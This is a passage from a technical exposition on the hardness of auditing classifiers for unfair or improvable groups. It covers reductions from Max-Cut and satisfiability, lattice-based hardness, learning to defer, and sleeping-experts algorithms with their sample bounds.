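A certificate may contain any competing model, so an auditor who cannot find a good halfspace can try another kind of model. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, notes that no NP-hardness results are known for learners that may output any kind of model, and considers it unlikely that P ≠ NP alone will yield any without a breakthrough. The existing hardness results for these learners rely on stronger assumptions, that certain problems from cryptography or certain random puzzles are hard.

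The update rule shows that these results apply to every kind of certificate. Let f be constant and the labels balanced, so that f has an error of 1/2. Suppose an auditor finds a pair (g, h) with a gain of ε, however complicated the group and the model. The repaired model, which uses h inside g and f outside, then has an error of 1/2 − ε. The auditor has therefore learned a model that does better than chance, though perhaps one outside H. If no efficient program can learn such a model, none can find the pair.

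The 2006 paper on noisy parities and halfspaces also contains an early result of this type. It shows that no efficient learner of any form can always beat a coin flip when some halfspace does, assuming the security of the Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem, an encryption method based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). But the proof only covers cases where the best halfspace is barely better than a coin flip, so the certificate an auditor would miss is tiny.

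Daniely removed this limitation with an assumption about random K-XOR puzzles. Each constraint in such a puzzle specifies whether an odd or an even number of K yes-or-no variables must be true. When a random puzzle has many constraints, even the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumed that no efficient algorithm can tell random puzzles from those in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints. Under this assumption, for every η > 0 and c > 0, no efficient learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/nᶜ on data with n yes-or-no features, even if some halfspace has an error of at most η. So no efficient program of any kind can guarantee finding a pair with a gain of 1 point, even when a pair with a gain of 49 points exists.

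Tiegel (2022) reached nearly the same conclusion from a better-established assumption in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*. One such problem is to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice to within a polynomial factor. If this is hard in the worst case, no efficient learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/poly(M) on data with M features, even if the best halfspace has an error as small as exp(−log^(1−c) M) for some constant c between 0 and 1, which goes to zero as M grows. Under this assumption, no efficient program can distinguish the labels in the data that the proof constructs from coin flips. The assumption is easier to accept than one about random puzzles, because it would fail only if an efficient algorithm could solve the problem for every lattice, and because much of modern cryptography relies on it.

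Weak agnostic learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which are true when at least one of several conjunctions holds. Suppose the true labels follow a formula with ten conjunctions, and half of the cases are positive. At least one of the ten must cover a tenth or more of the positive cases, and it covers no negative ones. That conjunction alone therefore classifies at least 55% of all cases correctly. A weak agnostic learner for conjunctions would find a model that beats a coin flip here, and boosting would combine such models into an accurate predictor of the whole formula. Feldman and colleagues call learning DNF formulas a major open problem, and Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz have since shown that it is hard if certain random logic puzzles are hard.

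Which hardness results apply depends on what the auditor must return. NP-hardness applies to audits for unequal rates, because they must return a group from G, and to audits that require a readable group or a simple model. If the auditor accepts any group and better model, only the results that rest on cryptographic or average-case assumptions are certain to apply. Well-behaved features do not always make the search easier. Hsu and colleagues prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that finding unfair halfspace groups stays hard even when the features follow a normal distribution.

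### Heuristics can still work on real data

People train useful classifiers even though learning is intractable in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues argue that audits can also succeed in practice, because the equivalence they prove between learning and auditing holds separately for each distribution. If a heuristic solves the learning problem on a particular dataset, it also solves the auditing problem on that dataset.

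The learning problem here is to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. A method that is good at predicting who will repay a loan may not be good at predicting which applicants a classifier will accept, or where the classifier is wrong.

The approach was tested on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 US communities with 122 features. The task was to predict which communities are among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a model that always predicts "lower crime" has an error of 30%. The 18 protected features included the shares of different racial groups among residents and police, and the average incomes of these groups. All 18 are numeric, and the subgroups were all the halfspaces they define.

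The program runs a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner chooses the halfspace over all 122 features that minimizes a mixture of prediction errors and penalties for the groups found so far. The auditor then looks for the group whose false positive rate under the average of the learner's past models differs most from the overall rate, again weighted by group size. If this weighted difference exceeds a set limit, the learner gets a penalty for that group. In theory each side needs an exact solver for its own problem, but in the experiment both used linear regression.

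Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Varying the limit produced a range of models, from one with an error of about 21% and no measured unfairness to one with an error of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean, for instance, that a group's low-crime communities make up a quarter of the dataset and have a false positive rate 10 percentage points from the overall rate.

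On these data, the most equal model has a 21% error, and the most accurate has a 12% error. The more accurate model and the group of all communities form a certificate of sub-optimality against the other model, with a gain of 9 points, or about 180 communities. An auditor who required equal false positive rates would choose the less accurate model.

The experiment shows that the procedure can settle on useful models, but not that the auditor found the worst groups. "No unfairness" means only that the regression found none. Hsu and colleagues object that linear regression gives no guarantee in this role, even in principle, and a small example shows how it can fail. Suppose seven low-crime communities have values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 30 on a single protected attribute, and the classifier wrongly labels those with 4, 5 and 6 as high-crime. The overall false positive rate is 3/7. The group "3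 or less" has no false positives, so its unfairness is 3/7 × 3/7, or about 0.18. But the community at 30 tilts the regression line downward, and the line crosses the overall rate at the average value, 7.3. The auditor can then return only the community at 30 or the other six together. Both groups have an unfairness of about 0.06, a third of the true maximum.

Kearns and colleagues also measured everything on the same 1,994 communities they used for training, and treated these as the whole population. They wanted to test the computation rather than how well the results carry over to new data. They did not compare the regression with an exact search, so their results do not show how much unfairness the regression missed.

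## Is the joint search hard even when each half is easy?

The hardness results so far start from one learning problem that is already hard, such as finding a good halfspace for noisy labels. Suppose instead that both steps of the alternating search are fast, so one program quickly finds the best group in G for any fixed model, and another quickly finds the best model in H for any fixed group. In October 2026, Okoroafor proved that no efficient algorithm can combine the two programs to find the best pair for all classes unless P = NP.

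### A sum that depends on both choices

Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let g(x) be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. On n cases, the gain of a pair is

gain(g, h) = (1/2n) × Σ yᵢ g(xᵢ) (h(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)).

The part of this sum that contains both g and h is a sum of products. Okoroafor studies a more general sum of the same kind,

Σ w_r g(x_r) h(x_r),

in which each input x_r has a weight w_r that can be any positive or negative number. The sum is bilinear, which means that it is linear in h when g is fixed and linear in g when h is fixed.

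A pair oracle can maximize any such sum. Okoroafor's version accepts a separate reward for each of the four outputs a pair can give on an input. The auditor sets the reward to w_r for "in the group, label +1", to −w_r for "in the group, label −1", and to zero for both outputs outside the group.

### Encoding a maximum cut

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some of them, called edges. If every vertex has a plus or a minus sign, an edge is cut when its ends have different signs. The maximum cut is the largest number of edges that any choice of signs can cut. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that computing it is NP-hard.

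Okoroafor turns a graph with n vertices into two classes. Each group in G stands for a choice of signs s₁, …, sₙ, and each model in H stands for another choice, t₁, …, tₙ. The construction works as follows:

1. Create two inputs for each vertex paired with itself, (i, i), and two for each edge in each direction, (i, j) and (j, i).
2. Put the first input for (i, j) in the group only if sᵢ is +1, and put the second in every group.
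3. Let the model predict tⱼ on both inputs.
4. Choose a number aᵢⱼ, and give the first input the weight 2aᵢⱼ and the second the weight −aᵢⱼ.

If sᵢ is +1, both inputs count, and they add 2aᵢⱼtⱼ − aᵢⱼtⱼ = aᵢⱼtⱼ to the sum. If sᵢ is −1, only the second counts, and it adds −aᵢⱼtⱼ. In both cases the result is aᵢⱼsᵢtⱼ. (One input would not be enough, because membership is 1 or 0 while a sign is +1 or −1.)

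For a vertex paired with itself, the number aᵢᵢ is B₀ = n + 1. For each direction of an edge it is −1. The whole sum is then

B₀ × Σ sᵢtᵢ − Σ (sᵢtⱼ + sⱼtᵢ),

where the second sum runs over the edges. The first part is largest when the group and the model have the same signs, and B₀ is large enough to force this. For a fixed group, the sum multiplies tⱼ by B₀sⱼ minus the signs of the neighbors of vertex j. A vertex has at most n − 1 neighbors, so their signs can never outweigh B₀, and the best choice for tⱼ is sⱼ.

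Once the signs match, every cut edge adds 2 and every uncut edge subtracts 2. The largest possible value is therefore

B₀n − 2 × (number of edges) + 4 × (maximum cut).

Anyone who knows this value can work out the maximum cut.

Each class is easy to search alone. If the auditor gives each input a weight and looks for the group with the largest total weight, the total splits into separate parts for s₁, s₂ and so on, so a program can choose each sign independently, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The same is true of the model and its signs t₁, …, tₙ. The signs of different vertices affect one another only when the group and the model both vary.

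A triangle has three vertices and three edges, so B₀ is 4. Two of its vertices must have the same sign, so the maximum cut is 2. The largest value is 4 × 3 − 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14. The table shows the value for two choices of signs.

| | Model + + + | Model + + − |
|---|---|---|
| Group + + + | 6 | 2 |
| Group + + − | 2 | 14 |

An alternating search that starts with three plus signs stays at 6, as in the example of the two clinics, because changing only the group or only the model lowers the value to 2. An alternating search on any graph encoded this way keeps the signs it starts with, because the best model for a group has the same signs as the group, and the best group for a model has the same signs as the model.

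### Can an actual classifier produce these weights?

The lemma allows arbitrary weights, but in an audit every case counts equally and the gain also depends on f. We can show that a classifier's gains can still reproduce the hard sums, a question Okoroafor does not discuss.

We add a yes-or-no feature that f uses and that all the rules in G and H ignore. The classifier f predicts +1 when the feature is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". For each input with weight w, we put |w| cases with "yes" and |w| cases with "no" in the dataset, all labeled +1 if w is positive and −1 if it is negative, so f is wrong about half of them. For an input in the group, h corrects |w| mistakes if it labels the input correctly and makes |w| new ones if it doesn't. The net number of mistakes that the pair removes therefore equals Okoroafor's sum.

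For the triangle, this gives 108 cases, and f misclassifies 54 of them. The best pair removes 14 of these mistakes, which raises accuracy by 13 percentage points, while the pair with only plus signs removes 6. The weights are small whole numbers, so the dataset stays manageable for larger graphs too.

The classifier f can also be accurate overall, which matters because a classifier that is wrong half the time is unlikely to be audited. If we add 972 cases that f gets right and that no group in G contains, f has an error of 5% and the best pair still removes 14 mistakes. So finding the best pair can be NP-hard even when the classifier is accurate, the cases have equal weight, and a program can search each class separately in linear time.

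### What the lemma rules out

Unless P = NP, there is no efficient general method for building a pair oracle from two separate oracles, one for G and one for H. In Okoroafor's construction, the separate oracles run in linear time, so combining them with such a method would give an efficient program that computes maximum cuts.

This result concerns exact optimization over all possible classes. Particular classes may be easier, and a fairly good pair may be easy to find even in the hard examples. Random signs cut half of a graph's edges on average, which gives an average value of n(n + 1). A cut has at most n²/4 edges, so the largest value is less than 1.5 times that average. An alternating search from a random start therefore achieves, on average, more than two-thirds of the largest gain.

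The lemma also doesn't limit an auditor who uses a competing model from outside H. In the triangle dataset, each of the 18 inputs has only one correct label, so a lookup table with 18 entries makes no mistakes. It removes all 54 of f's mistakes, while the best pair from G and H removes 14.

Okoroafor points out that a multi-group learner might still work with only separate oracles if it can avoid the joint search. An auditor could use such a learner to find a group on which f can be improved. Suppose the learner returns a predictor q over which no pair in G and H has a gain of more than 0.01, and that some pair (g, h) has a gain of 0.03 over f. Then q is nearly as good as h on g, so the pair (g, q) has a gain of at least 0.02 over f. The auditor can fix q as the competing model and use one call to the oracle for G to find a group with a gain at least that large. Okoroafor leaves open whether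 a learner with only separate oracles can, in general, succeed with the smallest possible amount of data.

### Fitting one classifier to many groups

Ardeshir and colleagues study a related problem from the developer's side. They assume that every group in G has some model in H that makes no mistakes on it, though different groups may need different models. The developer wants one classifier that fits the training labels and agrees, on each group, with some model in H. They prove that finding such a classifier is NP-hard, even when there are few groups and a program can quickly find a model in H that fits any given labels.

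The proof starts from one-in-three satisfiability, a puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause has three statements, such as "a is true" or "b is false". The task is to set the variables so that exactly one statement in each clause holds.

Each clause becomes a group of four inputs, one for each of its three variables and one marker for the clause itself. For each clause, H contains the models that meet these conditions:

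- Their labels for the three variables make exactly one statement in the clause hold.
- They label this clause's marker +1 and every other marker −1.

The training data contain only the markers, all labeled +1. To fit them, the classifier has to agree on each group with a model made for that group's clause, so its labels for the variables satisfy the clause. Because it gives each variable the same label in every group, these labels satisfy every clause and solve the puzzle.

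Each group is easy to fit alone, but the models must agree wherever groups overlap. Suppose the first clause is "a is true, b is true, c is true" and the second is "a is false, b is true, d is true". If the model for the first group makes b true, it must make a false. Two statements in the second clause then hold, so no model for the second group agrees with these labels. If the first model makes a true instead, b is false, and making d true satisfies the second clause.

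This does not make certificates hard to find. With one group per clause, an auditor can train the best model for each group and keep the group and model with the largest gain. The hard task is to build a classifier of the prescribed form for which no certificate exists.

Combining models by vote avoids the difficulty. The developer trains one model for each group and ignores any disagreements. To classify a person, the models for all the groups that contain this person vote. Ardeshir and colleagues learn how much each vote should count from further labeled cases, with an algorithm from Tosh and Hsu. They mention that a weighted majority vote also works, and Okoroafor gives the details of one. Every model starts with weight 1, and the weights change after each new case:

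- If a model voted for the wrong label, halve its weight.
- If a model voted for the right label but the majority was wrong, multiply its weight by 1.5.
- Otherwise, leave its weight as it is.

Whenever the majority is wrong, the models that were right hold at most half of the voting weight. They gain no more weight than the others lose, so the total never grows. With 1,000 groups, no model's weight can exceed 1,000. If a model makes no mistakes on its group, its weight is multiplied by 1.5 each time the vote is wrong there. The vote can therefore be wrong on that group at most 17 times (log(1,000)/log(1.5) ≈ 17.04), however many cases there are.

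The final classifier gives each input the label that most of the successive votes would give it. It need not agree with any single model in H on a group, so the NP-hardness result does not apply. But the vote requires a trained model for every group, which is practical only if there are few enough groups to go through.

### The audited model as the expert

Research on learning to defer has produced a stronger hardness result and an exact algorithm for the joint search. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, in 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri pioneered training a predictor together with a deferral rule. The terms used in learning to defer correspond to those of an audit as follows.

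| Learning to defer | Audit |
|---|---|
| The expert | The audited model f |
| The classifier | The competing model h |
| The cases that the classifier keeps | The group g |
| The classifier and the expert together | The repaired model f′ |
| The reduction in error compared with the expert alone | The gain of the pair |

Mozannar and colleagues study the case where the classifier and the deferral rule are both halfspaces. Suppose some such pair, together with the expert, makes no mistakes. In audit terms, repairing f with this pair would remove all of f's errors.

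If somebody revealed the right group, linear programming would find a competing model, because a straight boundary separates the labels inside the group. If somebody revealed the right competing model instead, linear programming would find a group that contains the cases only h gets right and leaves out those only f gets right. With neither of them known, the problem becomes very hard. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, for any constant ε > 0, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair of halfspaces with a combined error of at most 1/2 − ε, unless NP = RP. (If NP were equal to RP, fast algorithms that make random choices could solve every problem in NP, which few researchers believe.)

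In the proof, f predicts 0 for everyone, so the repaired model predicts 1 exactly for the inputs that are in g and that h labels 1. If g and h are halfspaces, these inputs form the intersection of two halfspaces. Finding a perfect pair therefore means finding two straight boundaries with all the positive cases, and no negative ones, on the "yes" side of both.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved this learning problem NP-hard in 1988, in a paper on training a neural network with only three nodes. Two of the nodes are halfspaces, and the third combines their answers. In 2011, Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket showed that even doing better than random guessing by a fixed margin is hard. The problem stays hard when the learner may return any function of a fixed number of halfspaces. Proposing a few more pairs would therefore not help the auditor, because a constant model repaired with, for example,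 five pairs of halfspaces is a function of ten halfspaces.

The labels in the hard datasets are nearly balanced, so a perfect pair gains almost 50 points over the constant f. Yet no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair of halfspaces that gains even 1 point. In this respect the theorem is much stronger than the Max-Cut lemma, which is only about finding the very best pair. But it is also weaker, because for halfspaces each half of the search is easy only when the other half is already right. If an auditor fixes a poor group, finding the best halfspace on it can itself be NP-hard.

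Mozannar and colleagues also consider data for which the best pair is only nearly perfect. The problem is then hard if P ≠ NP, a slightly weaker assumption. In that proof the expert is wrong about every case. An auditor could reverse all the labels of such an f, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reversed labels need not form a halfspace.

### Exact search by integer programming

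The integer program from the same paper finds the best pair of halfspaces exactly, if the solver has time to finish. The objective is linear, but the program also has to connect each yes-or-no variable to the side of the boundary on which the case lies. Let r be 1 if the expert handles a case and 0 if the case is in the group, and let R·x be the weighted sum of features that defines the deferral rule. The program requires

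K(r − 1) + γr ≤ R·x ≤ Kr + γ(r − 1),

where γ is a small positive number and K is a bound on the size of R·x. If r is 1, R·x must lie between γ and K. If r is 0, it must lie between −K and −γ. With γ at zero, a rule whose weights are all zero would satisfy the constraints for any values of r, and the connection would be lost. Similar constraints determine which cases h gets wrong.

With 1,000 cases and 30 features, the program has 2,000 yes-or-no variables, 1,060 continuous ones and 4,000 constraints. An auditor can add other linear constraints, such as a limit on the share of cases that go to the expert, an example from Mozannar and colleagues. In an audit, a limit of 95% would rule out groups with less than 5% of the data. They also suggest a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting.

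They tested the program on artificial data for which a perfect pair existed. It always reached zero training error, whether they kept 1,000 cases and added features or kept 30 features and added cases. Running time depended mainly on the number of cases. It also rose with the number of features until there were about as many features as cases, after which a perfect fit became easier to find.

With noisy data, a search that finds the best pair of group and model on the training cases can still miss the best pair for the population. In one test with 1,000 training cases, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The integer program's pair had an error of 11.2% on new cases, probably because the program had fitted some of the noise. The best earlier method had an error of 21.4%.

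For larger datasets, Mozannar and colleagues train a network with their new loss, which for each case is

−2 log(s(y) + 1[f(x) = y] × s(?)),

where s(y) and s(?) are again the shares for the true label and for deferring. When f is right, a network that puts nearly all of its share on deferring has a loss close to zero. Under the earlier loss of Mozannar and Sontag, the network would still pay a large penalty for a low s(y), so it has to learn labels for cases that it passes to f anyway. In the noisy test, the new loss led to an error of 17.8%.

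The global minimum of this loss gives a perfect pair if the class contains one. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because the loss is not convex and gradient descent may stop at a local optimum. Gradient descent found pairs with zero training error in the artificial tests, but it is not guaranteed to do so on other data.

The benefit of searching jointly depended heavily on the data. Mozannar and colleagues compared joint training, using their loss, with a simple method that first trains the classifier on all the data and then learns when the expert is likely to be right. In one test with ten image categories, a simulated expert was perfect on five and guessed on the rest. Joint training reached 79.5% accuracy, and the simple method reached 62.1%. On nine tasks with real human answers, including hate speech, chest X-rays and predictions of reoffending, the two methods differed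 by at most 1.2 points, and the simple method did slightly better on three.

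## When can the search be done efficiently, and how much data does it need?

An auditor who cares about only ten groups can avoid the joint search by running ERM once on each group's members and choosing the group and model with the largest gain. The search is hard in Okoroafor's Max-Cut construction partly because there are 2ⁿ groups, one for each assignment of signs to n vertices.

An algorithm counts as efficient here if it makes few calls to an oracle and does little other work, even if the calls themselves are hard to compute. For example, with noisy labels, finding the best halfspace for even one group is NP-hard in the worst case. In practice, an auditor would use ordinary training software, with no guarantee that the result is close to the best.

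### Sleeping experts

After training a model for each group, a developer may want to combine them into one predictor that does well on every group. The update rule does this one pair of group and model at a time. Another method is a weighted vote among sleeping experts, an idea from 1997. An expert is any source of predictions, and a sleeping expert makes predictions only for some cases. Here each group's model predicts only for that group's members, so the model for over-65s loses no weight for mistakes it would make on children.

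The weighted vote described earlier relies on every group having a model that makes no mistakes. Okoroafor also gives a version for noisy data. All N models start with weight 1/N, and for each new case the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the awake models at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and use its label.
2. When the true label arrives, compute the average loss of the awake models, weighted in the same way.
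3. Multiply each awake model's weight by 1 + η × (average loss − the model's own loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a 70-year-old at the northern clinic has a complication. The clinic's model predicted it, the model for over-65s did not, and the two models have equal weight. Their average loss is 1/2, so with η = 0.1 the weight of the clinic's model rises by 5% and the weight of the other falls by 5%, which leaves the total weight unchanged.

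Because the weights always add up to 1, no model can beat the vote on its own group by much. Suppose a group has m members in the data, and the vote is expected to make A more mistakes on them than the group's own model. For |v| ≤ 1/2, log(1 + v) is at least v − v², so the logarithm of the model's weight ends at −log N + ηA − η²m or higher. It cannot exceed zero, which gives

A ≤ (log N)/η + ηm.

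With 1,000 groups, 10,000 members and η = 0.026, A is at most about 526, or 5.3 percentage points of error. With a million groups and the best choice of η, the bound rises only to 7.4 points, because it depends on the number of groups, N, only through its logarithm.

To make predictions for new people, the developer keeps the weights from every round. For each new person, the program picks a past round at random and uses that round's weights in the vote. Those weights were fixed before the round's label arrived, so the round was a fair test of them.

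Tosh and Hsu's sleeping-experts algorithm uses one expert for every pair of a group in G and a model in H, when both classes are finite. On a group with n_g training examples, the error of its predictor exceeds that of the best model by about √(log(|G||H|)/n_g). A developer who knew in advance which group would matter could achieve √(log|H|/n_g), so serving every group adds only log|G| inside the square root. The algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to 1/(ε²γ) to come within ε of the best model on every group that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. The guarantee for Prepend, Tosh and Hsu's list of updates, requires a number proportional to 1/(ε³γ²). For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, these factors are 4,000 and 800,000, before constants and logarithms.

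One drawback is that two patients with identical records may get different predictions. Another is that the algorithm has to keep a weight for every pair, and Deng and Hsu doubt that a practical implementation exists. Training one model per group first, as Tosh and Hsu also suggest, reduces this to one weight per group but still requires a list of the groups.

### When each person belongs to few groups

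The list can be short even if the number of possible groups is very large. For example, five attributes, such as age in years, occupation and home district, might each have 100 possible values. If a group can require any one value of each attribute or ignore the attribute, there are 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion, possible groups. But each person belongs to only 32 of them. A group that contains a 43-year-old nurse must either require age 43 or ignore age, and the same two options for each of the other four attributes give 2⁵ groups.

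Okoroafor says a class has membership at most k if no input belongs to more than k groups. If we add up the population shares of all the groups, we count each input at most k times, so the total is at most k. At most k/γ groups can therefore have a share of γ or more. With k = 32 and γ = 1%, that is at most 3,200 of the 10.5 billion groups.

A program can find these groups from a sample without labels. It lists the groups that contain each person in the sample and keeps those that appear at least half as often as a group of share γ would on average. This leaves at most 2k/γ groups, or 6,400 in the example. A sample of

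m ≥ (8/γ) × log(k/(γζ))

people is enough to keep every group of share γ or more, except with probability ζ. For ζ = 0.05, this is about 8,900 people.

The gain of a group-model pair cannot exceed the group's share of the population, so an auditor looking for gains of at least one percentage point can ignore every group that makes up less than 1% of the population. The auditor can then run ERM once on each remaining group, at most 6,400 runs in total, to get the competing models and compare their gains directly, without searching over pairs.

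Okoroafor combines these models with sleeping experts to train a single predictor. About (d_H + log(k/δ))/ε² labeled examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no pair of a group in G and a model in H has a gain above ε over the predictor. The algorithm makes at most 2k/ε calls to an ERM oracle for H. The VC dimension of the groups does not appear in the sample bound because a class with membership k has VC dimension at most 1 + log₂ k.

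k is 2ᵃ, where a is the number of yes-or-no attributes, so the method works well only for a few attributes. For 20 attributes, k is about a million, and the upper bound on the number of groups with a share of 1% or more is 105 million. The true number can be lower. If the attributes were independent and each split the population in half, a group defined by six conditions would contain 1.6% of people and one defined by seven would contain 0.8%. About 3.1 million groups would then have a share of at least 1%, which is still a lot of models to train. With 100 attributes, k is about 10³⁰. Because k grows exponentially with the number of attributes, the method does not contradict the result that finding a good conjunction is NP-hard.

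The program must also be able to list the groups that contain a given person. This is easy for combinations of attributes, but an ERM oracle for G does not provide such a list. If the groups are all the halfspaces, each person belongs to infinitely many.

The search is easiest when the groups form a hierarchy. If a company divides people by race, then by sex within each race, and then by age, each person belongs to four groups, including the whole population. Deng and Hsu prove that their tree, which always gives the same person the same prediction, comes within about √(log(|H||G|)/n_g) of the best model on each group. This bound matches the one for sleeping experts and improves on the one for Prepend, which shrinks only with the cube root of the amount of data.

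They also tested the tree on 12 census datasets, with four hierarchies built from attributes such as state, race, sex, age and education. On test data, it was consistently at least as accurate as Prepend. It also improved on a single model for everyone and on separate models for each group, perhaps because small groups have too little data to train a good model. The order of the attributes determines which intermediate groups the tree covers, but the findings were similar for every order.

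### Audits of normally distributed data

Restricting the data instead of the groups can also make the search easier. Hsu and colleagues study audits in which the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. They check for unequal acceptance rates (violations of statistical parity), not avoidable errors, and use the same size-weighted measure of unfairness as Kearns and colleagues.

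Their negative result covers groups defined by any halfspace. It assumes that a problem called learning with errors is hard even for algorithms that run for a sub-exponential time. The problem is to tell noisy linear equations, of which one sees only remainders after division, from random numbers, and many encryption systems depend on its difficulty. Let M be the number of features and c any constant above 1/2. Under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two situations:

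- Every halfspace group has exactly the overall acceptance rate.
- Some halfspace group has an unfairness of order 1/(log M)ᶜ.

Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a group with even a 1/poly(M) fraction of the largest unfairness, or to determine whether an unfair group exists.

In the proof, the classifier accepts and rejects people in thin alternating stripes at right angles to a hidden direction, with a little noise, and accepts half of the people overall. Two halfspaces can face each other and overlap only inside one accepted stripe. Together they cover everyone, and they count the people in the overlap twice. Nearly everyone in the overlap is accepted, so at least one of the halfspaces must have an acceptance rate above one half. An auditor who knew the hidden direction could find such a halfspace immediately, but an auditor who doesn't know it and has limited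 computing time can't distinguish the decisions from coin flips.

The same data make certificates hard to find. If the stripes are the true labels and f gives everyone the same label, a competing model that follows the stripes gets nearly every label right, a gain of almost 50 points. But if a polynomial-time algorithm could find any pair with a gain of even one point, checking that pair on new data would distinguish the labels from coin flips.

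The hardness result for halfspaces does not rule out an efficient algorithm that finds every halfspace group whose unfairness is above a fixed level, because the unfairness in the hard examples shrinks as the number of features grows. Hsu and colleagues know of no method for general halfspaces whose error can be made smaller than a constant.

Their positive result is for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, which is the average of the data. Each of these contains exactly half of the population. Among groups of the same size, the most unfair one is the best or worst predictor of the classifier's decisions, so an algorithm that learns such halfspaces can also find unfair groups. For any ε and δ above zero, their algorithm uses

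N = M^poly(1/ε) × poly(1/ε) × log(1/δ)

examples and runs in time polynomial in N and M. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a group whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by within 2ε of the largest difference for any such group. This was the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for a nontrivial class of combined attributes, meaning that the running time is polynomial for each fixed ε. The exponent grows quickly, though. Even if it were only 1/ε, 20 features and ε = 0.05 would require 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, examples.

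The learning algorithm behind this result works for any labels, so an auditor can run it on the true labels and get a competing model for the whole population that is nearly as accurate as the best halfspace through the origin. Using it to predict f's mistakes would be less useful, because the group where it predicts mistakes would contain half of the population. Reversing f on that group could help only if f were wrong about more than a quarter of everyone.

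Real features are rarely normal. Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods for testing whether a dataset has the properties that such algorithms need.

### Repeated searches with a pair oracle

An auditor with a pair oracle can find the best pair against a fixed f in one call. Repairing f until no certificate remains takes repeated calls. The loop by Globus-Harris and colleagues uses new data in every round and needs about (d_G + d_H + log(1/δ))/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Prepend has a similar bound. In October 2026, Okoroafor showed that a different algorithm can train a predictor with no remaining certificate above ε from about (d_G + d_H + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again up to logarithmic factors.

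### A game between a predictor and a player who proposes pairs

The algorithm plays a game with one round per training example. In each round:

1. The player draws a large number of pairs at random, before seeing the next case.
2. The predictor picks at random one of the drawn pairs whose group contains the case, and uses its model's label. If no group contains the case, it predicts +1.
3. The true label arrives. Every pair (g, h) in the two classes gets a payoff, which is zero if the case is outside g and otherwise the predictor's loss minus the loss of h.

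The player wants pairs with high payoffs, meaning pairs that beat the predictor, but the voting rule in the second step prevents the drawn pairs from beating it on average. Suppose the player draws five pairs, and three of their groups contain a certain patient. Two of those three models predict a complication, so the predictor predicts one with probability 2/3. If the patient has a complication, the predictor's expected loss and the average loss of the three models are both 1/3. If the patient doesn't, both losses are 2/3. The average expected payoff of the five pairs is therefore zero, whatever the true label.

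The player favors pairs that would have earned the most so far. It multiplies the evidence from each past round by a randomly altered weight, then calls the pair oracle to find the pair with the highest total. The random changes prevent small differences in the totals from determining every choice. Gon Buzaglo and Elad Hazan proved in 2026 that this strategy does well when cases are random draws, and Okoroafor extended their result to hold with high probability. When cases come in an arbitrary order, no method that relies on an optimization oracle can succeed in time much below the square root of the number of options.

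(The strategy was designed for functions with two outputs, but a pair has four, since a case can be in or out of the group and the model can give either label. The algorithm therefore shows the player the payoff of one randomly chosen output per round. On average, this ranks the pairs in the same order as their full payoffs.)

After n rounds, the player's total payoff is within about √(nd) of the best fixed pair's, where d = d_G + d_H. The voting rule keeps the player's total near zero, so no fixed pair can have a total payoff much more than √(nd), or √(d/n) per round. The per-round payoff is at most ε once n reaches about d/ε². Each round's predictor is fixed before its example arrives, so the algorithm can learn from all the earlier examples and still test the predictor fairly on the new one, without splitting the data.

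The final predictor picks a past round at random and votes with the pairs from that round. Okoroafor also gives a version that always labels the same input the same way, which works when the inputs can be put in order, as rows of numbers can. It divides the inputs into many small cells and makes the random choice once per cell. For inputs that occur often, it uses extra data to estimate which label is better.

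The game uses less data than the repair loop as ε shrinks, but far more computation. With d = 40 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the repair loop needs 320,000 examples and at most 40 oracle calls. The game needs 16,000 examples but about 256 million calls, and it stores as many pairs. But the sample size in the theorem also contains the fourth power of log(2n), which is more than 10,000 here and outweighs the twentyfold reduction in data. The result establishes how the required data grows as ε shrinks, but it does not yet give auditors a better method for ordinary datasets.

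### Why no algorithm can need much less data

Okoroafor proves that any learner, even one with unlimited computing power, needs at least a constant times (d_G + d_H + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. The bound holds for small ε and δ if G contains the whole population and the complement of each group in G, and H contains some model and its reverse. Some such conditions are necessary because if H contains only one model, for example, using that model is optimal and requires no data.

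The proof uses a known lower bound for agnostic learning. If the whole population is one of the groups, a multi-group learner must do nearly as well overall as the best model in H, which requires d_H/ε² examples. For the d_G term, suppose H contains a model h and its reverse. Each group g then defines a combined classifier that uses h inside g and the reverse outside. If a predictor's error is within ε of h's on g and within ε of the reverse's outside g, its overall error is within 2ε of the combined classifier's. A multi-group learner therefore also learns the class of combined classifiers, which has the same VC dimension as G and so requires about d_G/ε² examples.

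The guarantee is weaker for small groups. To come within ε of the best model on every group that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, the game needs about d/(γ²ε²) examples. The sleeping-experts approach needs a number that grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ², which reduces the requirement by a factor of 100 when γ is 1%. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm with a pair oracle can match this smaller sample size when the classes are infinite.

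### When every group has a perfect model

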